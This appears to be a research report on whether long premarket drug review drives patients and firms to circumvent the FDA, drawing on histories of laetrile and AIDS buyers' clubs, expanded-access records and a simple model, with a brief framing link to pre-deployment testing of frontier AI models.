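# How the length of safety review drives circumvention: evidence from drug approval and lessons for AI pre-deployment testing

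## How drug review works, and why waiting might send people around it

A premarket safety review keeps a product off sale until an authority has examined the evidence on it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines, and a company usually spends most of a decade producing the evidence. Some patients, doctors and firms use or supply a medicine before its ordinary review ends, or without one. Here, "circumvention" means all such use and supply, whether or not the law allows it.

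Critics of slow regulation often argue that waiting drives people to go around review. If they are right, the usual trade-off between speed and safety only partly holds. Past some point, a longer and more careful review would expose more people to dangerous products, because fewer people would wait for the result. If they are wrong, a faster review would reduce scrutiny for little benefit.

The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Pre-deployment testing means testing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before its release. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and dangerous behavior, such as deceiving the model's operators. The developer's own staff do most of this testing. Outside evaluators, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits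 such as METR, do some of it, often in days or weeks, while the FDA has months to review a drug.

### From the laboratory to a decision

A company first tests a new medicine in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application with the animal toxicity data, manufacturing details and trial plans. The agency has 30 days to respond, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. It can impose a "clinical hold" if the trial would put participants at unreasonable risk, but holds are rare. More often, the FDA sends comments and lets the company go ahead.

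Human testing then runs through three phases, for which the same guide gives typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred patients | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | about 25–30% |

In Phase 1, researchers look for a tolerable dose and acute side effects. In Phase 2, they give the drug to people with the disease, usually in groups too small to establish whether it works. Most of the safety data come from Phase 3, because rare or slow side effects show up only in a large group followed for a long time.

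If we multiply the rates, about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that start human testing get through all three phases. A drug that has just finished phase 1 has an 8 to 10 in 100 chance of getting through the remaining two. So a patient who gets hold of a drug at that stage is probably taking one that will never reach the market.

The company next files its marketing application. The FDA says it has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and that it aims to act on at least 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and to finish priority ones in six. It can approve the drug or send a "complete response letter", which rejects the application in its current form. The company can fix the problems and apply again, which starts a second review cycle.

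The traditional standard for an application was two large controlled trials, although the FDA has approved many drugs with one since Congress changed the law in 1997. In February 2026, BioPharma Dive reported, the agency's then commissioner, Marty Makary, and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial would be the new default. By July the agency's acting head was retreating from some of the policies Makary had announced in journals, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, so it is uncertain whether the one-trial default still stands.

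Even a full set of trials leaves much unknown. The law professor Erika Lietzan writes in *The Tradeoffs Involved in New Drug Approval* that approval means a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for most people, based on the data so far. More testing would always give more certainty, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

### Where the years go

A promising drug goes through two waits before it reaches pharmacies, and people arguing about the FDA tend to treat them as one. Development time is the years a company spends producing evidence. Review time is the period from a complete application to the FDA's decision.

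Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, found that 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 took a median of 8.3 years to get from the first human test to approval, including the FDA's review. The median review took 9.6 months for drugs first approved in 2014–18, according to Papanicolas and colleagues (2026) in *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, and 11.7 months for novel drugs approved in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. FDA review therefore takes up roughly a tenth of the time from first human test to approval, and a smaller share if one counts the laboratory years before that.

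More recent data point the same way. A July 2026 study in *JAMA Health Forum* followed 519 US drugs approved from 2014 to 2024. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) reports that these drugs took a median of 9.3 years to go from the first human test to coverage by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, and that clinical development took up the largest part of that time.

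The FDA cut its review time from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, according to an earlier AJMC article, but the time from first human study to approval stayed at about eight years. The trials, or the gaps between them, must have lengthened by about as much as the review shortened.

Brown and colleagues also estimated the effects of the FDA's expedited programs. Priority review, which shortens the agency's target from 10 months to six, was associated with a review 103 days shorter. It had no detectable link to total development time, though they note that the sample may have been too small to show one. Accelerated approval, in which the FDA accepts an early sign of benefit on condition that a later trial confirms it, was associated with development about three years shorter. This much larger effect comes from changing what the company has to prove. The advantage may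 be fading, though. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Researchers find similar drug development to reimbursement timelines for major markets* that, in the *JAMA Health Forum* data, US drugs on an expedited route took 9.35 years in the latest period, compared with 9.22 for standard ones.

The months spent in review still matter. Brown and colleagues estimate that a drug that fails its first review spends an average of 829 more days under review, so an unlucky applicant can wait about three years at the FDA. Firms also pay heavily for faster review. The FDA awards some companies a transferable voucher for priority review, which takes about 120 days off the target, and these vouchers have sold for $100 million or more, which is nearly $1 million a day. Patients may find this last stretch the hardest to accept, because the trial results are out, the drug exists in finished form, and only the FDA's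 decision is missing.

### The ways around

The mildest form of circumvention is an exception the regulator grants. Expanded access, also known as compassionate use, lets a patient with a serious or life-threatening illness take an unapproved drug outside a trial. NYU Langone's *Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access Frequently Asked Questions* describes the steps. The patient's doctor finds a candidate drug and asks the company for it. If the company agrees, the FDA checks the treatment plan, confirms the patient could not join a trial instead, and sometimes adjusts the dose. An ethics board at the hospital then reviews the plan and the consent form. The process is lawful, and the FDA still receives reports of side effects.

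The federal right-to-try law of 2018 lets some patients get unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission. A patient with a life-threatening condition who has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial can ask a company directly for a drug that has completed phase 1 and is still in development. The FDA learns of the treatment from the company's annual summary, which need not identify the patient or the doctor, and Lietzan points out that the agency cannot stop a treatment that is going badly. Under both routes, the company can refuse. That limits how much either route can help impatient patients, and companies have reported only a few right-to-try uses a year.

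Gray markets are open or half-open sales of unapproved products, made possible by gaps in the law or a lack of enforcement. Lietzan (2019), in *Access Before Evidence and the Price of the FDA's New Drug Authorities*, counts thousands of prescription drugs on the US market without FDA approval, many of which have been sold for half a century or longer. Selling them is illegal, but the agency lacks the staff to pursue them all and goes after the ones that present health problems. In her main example, which is more recent, doctors had spent nearly a decade treating *Clostridium difficile*, a dangerous gut infection, with stool from healthy donors, and at least one stool bank shipped donor stool around the country while the FDA held back from enforcement.

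Neither of her examples fits the theory that slow review drives people away. The old prescription drugs were not awaiting review, because their makers already had a market and little reason to pay for trials. The stool banks, too, were selling a treatment while drug companies were still developing rival products. Cost and weak enforcement explain these markets at least as well as waiting does, and any claim about review length has to address those explanations.

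People and firms can also go to another country. Patients can travel or import drugs, and companies can run trials or seek approval abroad first. There is little evidence that companies do this to escape a slow FDA review. Papanicolas and colleagues tracked 241 drugs through five regulators and found that companies filed 70 percent of them with the FDA first. The median review ranged only from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 in the European Union, while the median lag before a company applied ranged from zero in the US to 18.5 months in Australia, so patients outside the US were mostly waiting for companies to apply. The sample excludes drugs that neither the FDA nor its European counterpart approved, so it would miss a firm that avoided both. Bilodeau (2026), in *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, reports that the US continues to lose ground to China in clinical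 trials, but those trials take place during development, years before the FDA has an application to review.

The last route keeps the review but uses political pressure to shorten it. In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot meant to cut review from 10–12 months to one or two for products that served chosen national priorities. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that 22 drugs received vouchers and the FDA approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. The legal standard for approval stayed the same. Critics suspected favoritism toward companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as those on drug prices. RAPS's *DIA* reported from an industry meeting that Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's office for new drugs, called the timeline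 almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". In November 2026 Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this.

### Two errors and what each costs

A regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless product, or by keeping a good one from people who need it. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, respectively. Some legal writing, including Lietzan's, reverses the numbers, so plain words are safer. Delaying a good drug is the second kind of error. If the FDA approves a drug after an extra year of testing, the drug was just as good during that year, but patients went without it.

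Critics argue that the FDA's incentives favor delay because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and get news coverage, while people who die waiting for a good drug go unnoticed. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the free-market foundation FEE, calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard". The argument is a plausible account of what officials fear, but it does not show that the FDA is too slow. That would require comparing the harm from approving bad drugs with the harm from delaying good ones.

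Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to do that weighing for the pass mark of a drug trial. A useless drug will sometimes beat a placebo by luck, and regulators conventionally set the pass mark so that a useless drug passes 2.5 percent of the time. A lower pass mark lets more useless drugs through and rejects fewer good ones. A larger trial reduces both errors but takes longer.

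The working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the arithmetic. It gives every outcome a cost in health:

- Approving a useless drug with side effects costs 0.07 per patient, a figure that the authors derive from US data on harm from medical treatment.
- Rejecting a good drug costs as much per patient as the disease is severe. Severity is deaths plus years lived with disability (weighted by how disabling the condition is), divided by deaths plus the number of people who have the disease. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
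- Delay has its own price. Each extra participant per trial arm holds up a good drug for everybody, at 4/100,000 of the cost of rejecting it outright. A trial with 1,000 people per arm thus loses 4 percent of what the drug could have done.

The analysis starts from even odds that the drug works, then searches for the trial size and pass mark with the smallest expected total harm. For pancreatic cancer, where missing a good drug is about ten times as bad per patient as approving a useless one, the best pass mark would let a useless drug through 27.9 percent of the time. For prostate cancer, the rate is 1.2 percent, which is stricter than the convention. The published paper gives ranges of 23.9–27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

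Critics of the FDA like the first number, and the working paper's full table gives them some support. For 20 of the 25 deadly diseases in it, the conventional bar is stricter than the calculated one. The five exceptions are common conditions, including diabetes and breast cancer. But the table also weakens the case for shorter trials, because for 22 of the 25 diseases the calculated trial size is larger than the 1,345 participants per arm of a conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a working drug. So for most of these diseases, the calculation supports a lower bar but a longer wait.

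The figures are only as reliable as the severity scores and the single side-effect cost that the authors apply to every disease. A more basic gap is that the calculation leaves out circumvention. It assumes that no patient gets the drug outside a trial before it is approved.

### When going around pays

A small model can drop that assumption. Suppose a person would gain a benefit *b* from each month of earlier use, faces a wait of *T* months, and would pay a cost *C* to go around the review, counting money, effort, legal risk and the fear of a fake product. The person goes around when

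*b* × *T* > *C*.

All the numbers in this example are invented. There are 1,000 people who want the product, and their benefits from it are spread evenly from 0 to 10 points a month. The product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, a review of *T* months detects the harm with probability 1 − exp(−*T*/6), so a longer review is more likely to detect it, but each added month helps less. People who go around the review take the product whatever the review would have found, while those who wait take it only if it passes.

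Take a review of six months and a cost of 30. Anyone whose benefit exceeds 5 a month goes around, which is 500 people. If the product is harmful, all 500 meet the harm. So do the other 500 if the review misses it, which has a probability of exp(−1), or 37 percent, and adds 184 people on average. That makes 684, and since the product is harmful only one time in ten, the expected number of people exposed to a harmful product is about 68. The same steps give the other entries:

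| Review length | Chance of detecting harm | Cost 30: go around | Cost 30: expected exposed | Cost 120: go around | Cost 120: expected exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 0 | 61 | 0 | 61 |
| 6 months | 63% | 500 | 68 | 0 | 37 |
| 12 months | 86% | 750 | 78 | 0 | 14 |

With no review, the figure would be 100. The effect of a longer review depends on how easy the review is to circumvent. When circumvention is easy, lengthening the review from three months to 12 makes it much better at finding harm but still raises the number of people exposed, because three-quarters of them have gone around it before it ends. When circumvention is hard, the same change cuts exposure by more than three-quarters.

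The model also has a best review length, because exposure falls as the review gets longer only until the user who benefits most, at 10 a month, is about to leave. That happens at *T* = *C*/10, which is three months for a cost of 30 and 12 months for a cost of 120. After that, each added month loses more people than it protects. Even at a cost of 120, an 18-month review exposes about 37 people, no better than a six-month one, and a 24-month review exposes about 51. A regulator who wants more time for testing therefore has to make circumvention harder as well. This turning point depends on the even spread of benefits. If a few people were desperate and the rest barely interested, the desperate would leave early and a longer review would go on protecting everyone else.

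For drugs, *T* depends on when the patient learns of the drug. A patient who hears of it when human trials begin faces a median wait of about 100 months, so taking six months off the FDA's review would leave 94 and change few minds. For a patient who first reads about the drug when its phase 3 results come out, the review is most of the wait, and the same six months could halve it. Whether faster review reduces circumvention therefore depends partly on when demand for a drug begins, which varies by drug.

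The model leaves out a good deal, including the product's benefits, so a regulator who looked only at its last column would ban everything. In the nine out of ten cases where the product is sound, people who went around review gained months of use that those who waited missed.

The model leaves out price, and in it nobody has a reason to go around the review once it ends. But the gray-market treatments Lietzan describes were cheap before approval and expensive after it, because the FDA rewards the company that does the research with a temporary monopoly. For buyers who cannot afford the approved version, the incentive to go around may begin at approval.

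In the model, people also know when the decision will come. Real patients have to guess, and a second review cycle can add more than two years. A credible deadline might therefore persuade some of them to wait, even if the average review got no shorter.

The model also leaves out outright refusal. When a regulator rejects a product for good, people who still want it can never get it lawfully, so a faster decision only means they start looking elsewhere sooner.

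## Case histories: laetrile and AIDS drugs, 1962 to 1992

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show only that a new medicine was safe, and it could start selling the medicine if the FDA did not respond within 60 days. The 1962 amendments to the drug law also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the medicine worked. They ended this automatic approval and gave the agency 180 days to review an application (Zaich 2019, *An Examination of the Right to Try Act of 2017*). Congress passed the amendments after thalidomide, a sedative, caused an epidemic of birth defects, nearly all in Europe. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the US market because of poor safety data, so the new effectiveness requirement did not address the safety problem that had prompted it.

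The rule made trials larger and slower. Nichols (1991), in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*, reports that by 1980 a drug took about 10 years to get from the laboratory to patients. By 1990 it took perhaps 12, almost three of them in FDA review. Review was therefore a larger part of the wait than it is now, so if slow review ever led Americans to circumvent the FDA, we should find evidence of it in these decades.

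### The drug lag

To estimate what American patients were missing, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the US with Britain, which left questions of effectiveness mostly to doctors. His 1973 paper, *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, lists 180 new drugs in nine areas of medicine that reached either market between 1962 and 1971, and notes when each went on sale. *Regulation and Drug Development*, a 1975 book by Wardell and Lasagna from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, gives the full counts. A "drug-year" is one year in which one country had a drug and the other did not.

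| | Britain ahead | US ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries by the end of 1971 | 43, by 2.8 years on average | 25, by 2.4 years on average |
| Drugs still sold in only one country | 77, for 3.3 years on average | 21, for 3.2 years on average |
| Total drug-years | 376 | 127 |

Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. Britain's lead was widest in drugs for the heart, lungs and stomach, and the two countries were about even in cancer drugs. Cromolyn sodium, which prevents asthma attacks, reached American patients five and a half years after British ones, and the US was the 56th country to get it.

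Wardell and Lasagna checked whether Britain's earlier access to new drugs had led to injuries from bad ones, and found few. They identified two drugs sold only in Britain that later proved seriously toxic there, but judged the harm small compared with what older drugs were already causing. They concluded that the US had lost more than it gained from the delay. Britain had a safer type of sleeping pill five years before the US did, and in those years at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning with sedatives and sleeping pills. Wardell and Lasagna thought that promptly adopting the safer type would have prevented a third of the deaths from sleeping pills. But they based that fraction on New Zealand, where a safer pill had won a third of the market, so the estimate assumes that the people who died were as likely as anyone else to have switched.

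The lag includes development time and the company's choice of when to apply, as well as review time, and Wardell's counts do not separate these. They also start in 1962, so they cannot show how far behind the US was before the law changed. But the lag persisted. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 through 1987, found an average lag of 1.9 years in both halves of the last decade it examined. The lag has since reversed, and companies now usually apply to the FDA first.

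Wardell's figures indicate how much reason Americans had to go around the FDA, but he did not count how many did so. His book describes one lawful way, which is for doctors to prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed, though this puts them at some risk in a malpractice suit. American doctors used lidocaine, a local anesthetic, to treat irregular heartbeats for years, and it had become a drug of first choice before the FDA approved that use in 1971.

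### Laetrile

Laetrile was a loose name for products containing amygdalin, a substance in the kernels of apricots and other fruits that can release cyanide in the body. Sellers promoted it as a cancer treatment. *Amygdalin*, a 2022 review, repeats a report that 70,000 American cancer patients were using it in the 1970s.

Federal law barred shipping laetrile between states, but a state could allow its use within its own borders. In the law review note *Laetrile*, Block counted 17 states that allowed it by September 1978, and by 1980 there were 23.

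The reasons patients gave for using laetrile had little to do with waiting for approval. Eddy's *The Laetrile Controversy* points to the lack of a sure cure for cancer and the harsh side effects of surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. Glen Rutherford, a cancer patient, told an FDA hearing, "Let me choose the way I want to die" (quoted in Beauchamp's *Manufacture and Regulation of Laetrile*). He was asking the FDA to leave the decision to him, regardless of how long its review took.

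Rutherford was also a plaintiff in the lawsuit that decided the matter. In 1975 cancer patients and their spouses sued to stop the government from blocking shipments. A federal district court in Oklahoma ordered the government to let one plaintiff buy limited amounts, and later issued similar orders for others who swore in affidavits that they were terminally ill. For a while, some patients got an unapproved drug by court order. An appeals court sent the question of laetrile's legal status to the FDA, whose commissioner ruled in July 1977 that it was an unapproved new drug and that no adequate controlled study supported it. In 1978 the appeals court still sided with the patients, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" had no meaning for people who would die of cancer regardless of treatment.

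The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). The justices wrote that a drug can be effective for a dying patient if it delivers the longer life, better condition or reduced pain its seller promises, and that it is unsafe if no likely benefit offsets its potential harm. Doctors often cannot tell who is terminally ill except in hindsight, so an exemption for the dying would also reach people whom ordinary treatment could have saved. To show how sellers would use such an exemption, the Court listed earlier cancer "cures", including colored floodlamps and a paste made with limburger cheese. It left Congress free to create the exemption.

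By the time of the ruling, the National Cancer Institute had applied to test laetrile in people. It had already collected records of patients whom laetrile had supposedly helped and asked 12 oncologists to judge them without knowing which treatment each patient had received. The oncologists saw a response in six of 68 courses of laetrile, but the result was inconclusive. Charles Moertel and colleagues published the trial in 1982. They gave amygdalin, with the diet, enzymes and vitamins that laetrile clinics prescribed, to 178 cancer patients, most of them in good general condition. They found no substantive benefit in tumor size, symptoms or survival, and several patients had symptoms of cyanide poisoning or blood levels near the lethal range. The trial had no control group, and CAM-Cancer, a reference site on alternative cancer treatments, notes that nobody has run a randomized trial. But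 promoters had claimed cures and remissions, and a trial of this size would probably have detected frequent tumor shrinkage even without a control group.

A faster FDA review of laetrile would only have brought a quicker refusal, because the agency had no adequate study to review. Faster testing might have helped, since the trial results came out seven years after the lawsuit began, when almost half the states had already legalized the drug. Two years later, *Laetrile* (1984), an article in *Public Health Reports*, described the controversy as nearly over because the drug was, beyond reasonable doubt, worthless.

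### Buyers' clubs and the first reforms

People with AIDS also bought remedies that did not work, but some of the drugs they wanted turned out to be useful. The FDA approved the first of these, AZT, quickly. Researchers began a phase 2 trial in February 1986 and stopped it in September, when 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The manufacturer applied for approval in December, and the FDA granted it on March 20, 1987, less than four months later, without a phase 3 trial. But AZT was toxic, and many patients could not tolerate it or stopped benefiting from it.

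Buyers' clubs formed to find other treatments. They pooled members' money to buy in bulk, or found treatments that a patient could not easily get alone. LSE's *Citizens against AIDS and the FDA* (2021) dates one of the main clubs, the Healing Alternatives Foundation in San Francisco, to 1987. A customer's memoir, POZ's *Take Two*, describes dozens of people lining up at New York's People With AIDS Health Group in 1986 for frozen egg lipids from Israel and a 40-pill German enzyme treatment. Neither treatment worked. Later the clubs also stocked experimental drugs. Grinnell College's *Managing Your Own Survival* lists Compound Q, alpha interferon, Peptide T and ddC, an antiviral related to AZT.

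Since the 1960s, the FDA had let some patients have unapproved drugs, mostly when their doctors telephoned to ask. It agreed if the company would supply the drug, the doctor would prescribe it, the patient consented, and the treatment was not an obvious fraud or poison. This favored patients whose doctors knew which drugs were in trials, and Nichols reports that AIDS would have overwhelmed the system. In 1987 the FDA wrote a rule, the treatment IND (for "investigational new drug"), that let companies supply promising drugs to desperately ill patients who had no satisfactory alternative. In principle this could start as soon as phase 1 ended. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi 1991), a history based mainly on interviews with the participants, reports the activists' complaint that the FDA demanded almost as much evidence as for full approval, so that in practice the rule covered only the months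 of final review.

In 1988 the FDA adopted a policy of letting individuals import unapproved drugs for their own use. That October the activist group ACT UP demonstrated at the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, for greater access to experimental drugs. The same month, the FDA announced a plan to let drugs for life-threatening diseases skip phase 3 if phase 2 had shown that they saved lives, which might cut two to three years from the approval process. Patients' anger was part of the pressure on the agency, but Levi also traces the plan to a White House task force on deregulation, led by Vice President George Bush, and to drug companies that had complained about slow approval for years.

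The clubs took advantage of the import policy. In March 1989 the People With AIDS Health Group announced a nationwide network to import prescription drugs through foreign doctors and suppliers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Network Set to Import AIDS Drugs That Are Not Approved by FDA*. One of its main products was fluconazole, which treated a fungal brain infection that struck 10 to 15 percent of AIDS patients. Pharmacies in England, France, Denmark and Ireland already sold the drug, and people following it thought FDA approval was close. It cost about $800 a month, and insurers would not cover it. An FDA spokesman said the import policy was "for individuals, not organizations" but did not move to stop the network.

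Fluconazole is the clearest example in either case history of people going around the FDA because they were waiting for it to approve a drug. Even here, the organizers had a second motive. Peter Seitzman, a doctor working with the group, said he hoped the program would "embarrass the FDA".

The import network required a prescription or a letter confirming that a doctor was supervising the patient, and clubs gave members information about treatments, but nobody guaranteed what was in a capsule. In February 1992 the FDA reported on ddC it had collected from the clubs. Pink Sheet's *AIDS buyers clubs* quotes the agency's finding of "potentially serious variations in product potency and quality". Some capsules might be dangerously strong and others too weak to help. The FDA told the clubs it had inspected to stop shipping ddC, but Los Angeles Times' *Bootleg AIDS Drug Draws FDA Warning* reported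 that the agency did not intend to shut them down. An advocacy group replied that the clubs the FDA had not inspected, and their customers, needed the same warning.

### The parallel track and ddI

ACT UP's treatment committee had meanwhile proposed a "parallel track," which was more ambitious than the 1987 rule. Once a drug had passed phase 1, patients who could not join its trials and had no other treatment would get it while the trials continued. The committee first presented the proposal in April 1988 to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which ran the government's AIDS trials.

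The institute's director, Anthony Fauci, at first took the standard view that patients would not risk getting the comparison treatment in a trial if they could get the new drug elsewhere. Activists persuaded him that limiting the track to people who could not enter trials would solve this. It might also improve the trials, because some patients were joining only to get a drug and then ignoring the protocol. Fauci endorsed the idea in a speech in June 1989, without warning the FDA, and proposed ddI, another relative of AZT, made by Bristol-Myers, as a first candidate. Early results suggested that ddI was less toxic than AZT.

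Other people worried about where a looser rule would lead. William Schultz, a lawyer with the consumer group Public Citizen, supported the track but suggested that an FDA committee test it by asking whether it would let laetrile through. Laetrile could presumably pass a safety check, so Schultz also wanted some evidence of benefit.

In late July, officials, company staff, activists and community doctors met in New York and agreed that ddI should go to people with no other options. The government announced the program on September 28, 1989. Three trials would enroll about 2,600 patients. Outside the trials, patients who could not tolerate AZT could get ddI under the 1987 rule, and those whose disease was progressing despite AZT could get it under a separate safety protocol. Both groups were eligible only if they could not join a trial, either because they did not qualify or because they lived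 too far from one.

By March 2, 1990, the ddI program had enrolled 7,545 patients outside the trials and just over 700 inside them, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' "Dear Doctor" Letter Will Warn of ddI-Associated Pancreatitis*. By the time the FDA approved ddI in 1991, more than 23,000 people had received it free, according to NIH. This report counts lawful early use as circumvention, so the reform increased circumvention while putting it under a doctor's supervision.

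The supervision had some effect. Doctors had to report side effects every month, and by March 1990 they and the trial investigators had recorded 44 cases of pancreatitis, six of them fatal. The company prepared a warning letter to doctors. Newspapers reported that 290 patients had died in the access program and two in the trials. The FDA, the company and patient advocates attributed most or all of the difference to the access patients having been much sicker at the start. That is plausible, since the program admitted people whom AZT had failed and who were too ill for a trial, but it had no comparison group, so nobody could check the explanation.

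### Did early access slow the trials?

By early March 1990 about 400 people a week were entering the access program and about 45 the trials. The three trials had filled unevenly:

| Trial | Patients | Treatments compared | Enrolled by March 2, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | little or no earlier use of AZT | ddI or AZT | 23% of 1,500 |
| 117 | more than a year on AZT | ddI or AZT | about 22% of 750 |
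| 118 | unable to tolerate AZT | different doses of ddI | 57% of 360 |

That spring, Thomas Merigan, a Stanford researcher, told a government advisory committee that enrollment in the three trials had fallen from between 40 and 60 a week to 11, and that early access had probably delayed approval of both ddI and ddC. Pink Sheet's *AIDS Clinical Study Enrollment Should Be Assured Before Expanded Access* records the argument that followed. At 11 a week, filling the remaining 1,600 or so places would have taken nearly three years, compared with about eight months at the March rate.

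Daniel Hoth, who ran the institute's AIDS program, disagreed. He said that enrollment over the first six months had been as fast as in any earlier AIDS trial, and that it had dropped recently because new studies made AZT more attractive by showing that a lower dose worked as well with few side effects. Fauci blamed the timing. For the first eight weeks the trials were ready but had no ddI, while the access program had plenty, and he called this "a head start" rather than a parallel track. Stephen Carter, who led ddI research at Bristol-Myers, told an AIDS conference that the sharpest fall followed a *New York Times* article in March about deaths in the access program. He suspected that early access had some effect too, but said it was "impossible to know" how much, according to the Pink Sheet's *DDI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*.

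The table gives some evidence against the simplest version of Merigan's claim, that the access program was drawing patients away from the trials. Patients who could not tolerate AZT had the easiest route to ddI outside the trials, and 6,311 of them had taken it by March. If Merigan was right, trial 118, which enrolled these patients, should have had the most trouble filling, but it was the closest to full. It was also the smallest, however, and everyone in it got ddI, while patients in the other two might be assigned AZT. Patients seem to have avoided trials that might not give them the new drug. Early access would have made that easier for anyone whose doctor was willing to stretch the program's entry rules, although the company's records showed that patients were meeting those rules.

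Martin Hirsch, who chaired the advisory committee, suggested that a neutral panel examine the data. Levi, writing soon afterward, regretted that the government had not set up an independent evaluation. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 based on a small rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, without waiting for proof that patients lived longer. NIH says safety data from the access program helped speed that decision, and Pike, Daniels and colleagues (1994) report in *Expanded Distribution of an Investigational Drug* that on-site audits confirmed the data were valid. The program may well have both slowed the trials and sped up the review, but the ddI record does not show which effect was larger.

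### What happened to the clubs

The clubs did not fade after the reforms, which suggests that the reforms had not met the demand. The import network opened two years after the treatment IND, using the personal-import policy. In February 1992, more than two years after patients began getting ddI outside trials, the clubs were selling enough ddC to worry the FDA. They also sold approved medicines for much less than pharmacies did, so some of their customers were not waiting for a drug to be approved.

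Better drugs seem to have hurt the clubs more than the earlier reforms did. Combinations that included a new class of drug, the protease inhibitors, transformed AIDS treatment in 1995 and 1996. POZ's *Not Dead Yet*, written shortly afterward, reports that the switch to these combinations reduced the clubs' sales. At one New York club, sales in 1996 were 30 percent lower than the year before. More than a dozen clubs survived, and they increasingly emphasized treatment information, political advocacy and cheap supplements. The article is weak evidence, because its author was a customer and consultant of the clubs, and the club with the 30 percent drop sold mainly nutrients and herbs. Nobody seems to have published sales figures for the years around the earlier reforms, so those reforms may have slowed the clubs' growth unnoticed.

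Buyers clubs have continued because of drug prices. ContagionLive's *Buyers Clubs Big Business for HIV and HCV Drugs* describes later clubs for hepatitis C treatments and HIV-prevention pills, which regulators had already approved but many patients could not afford.

### What a shorter review would have changed

These histories are good evidence of the order of events, what people said they wanted, and how they got it. Patients organized before the government changed its rules, and clubs used a reform that the FDA had meant for individuals. The histories also show that the word "delay" covers different motives. Laetrile users wanted a drug the FDA had refused. The ddI patients wanted that drug right after phase 1, before the company had the evidence to apply for approval, so even an instant review would have left them waiting for the trials. Fluconazole patients wanted a drug that Europeans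 could already buy, and a faster American decision would have met their demand.

These cases don't show how many people a shorter review would have kept from going around the FDA. That would require knowing what the same patients would have done with a shorter wait, and the clubs left no count even of how many members bought fluconazole, let alone how many would have waited another six months. The cases are also a biased sample, since historians write about the drugs that people fought over. Wardell found 77 drugs that Britons could buy and Americans could not, and few if any of them became a cause as laetrile did. For most drugs, patients may not have known the drug existed, or may have had an older treatment that was good enough. An estimate would need records on many drugs, including those that people waited for instead of going around the FDA.

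## Records of legal early access: expanded access and right-to-try

Buyers' clubs kept few records, but legal early access to unapproved drugs is documented. The FDA publishes how many expanded-access requests it receives and allows, and companies have to tell it which drugs they supply under right-to-try. These records include drugs that drew no protests, but they leave out patients whom a company turned away and patients whose doctors never requested access.

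### How a request moves

A doctor can request a drug for one patient, or a company can set up a program for a group. The largest kind of program is the treatment IND, which the FDA created in 1987 during the AIDS epidemic. In every case, patients must have a serious illness and no comparable treatment, and giving them the drug must not interfere with its trials.

The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, lays out the steps for single-patient access in its slides *Expanded Access* (2026). Poddar's FDA presentation, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use*, gives the official time limits.

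| Step | Ordinary request | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor asks the company, which agrees or refuses | no deadline | no deadline |
| An ethics board reviews the plan | before treatment | doctor notifies the board within 5 working days of starting |
| The FDA reviews the request | up to 30 days | by phone or email, typically within hours |
| The doctor sends the FDA a written request | before treatment | within 15 working days of the FDA's permission |

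The "hours" come from *Availability of Investigational Medicines* (Puthumana, Miller and colleagues, 2018). In ordinary cases, treatment can start before the 30 days end if the FDA clears it. If the company already has a trial application on file, it can add the patient to that application, and the doctor then waits only for the ethics board.

Ethics boards seem to refuse few requests. Since October 2017, one board member has been able to approve a single-patient request without a full board meeting. WCG, a commercial ethics board that reviews these requests for free, says it approved every one it reviewed over four years.

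The company can still refuse. By the time a phase 2 or phase 3 trial begins, it must publish a policy on early access that includes how soon it will acknowledge a request, but it does not have to say how soon it will decide.

### How often the FDA refuses

The agency's latest published counts, in FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, run to fiscal year 2023, which ended that September. Adding up its figures for drugs and biological products gives these totals:

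| Fiscal year | Requests received | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,980 | 1,940 | 98.0% |
| 2020 | 9,434 | 9,379 | 99.4% |
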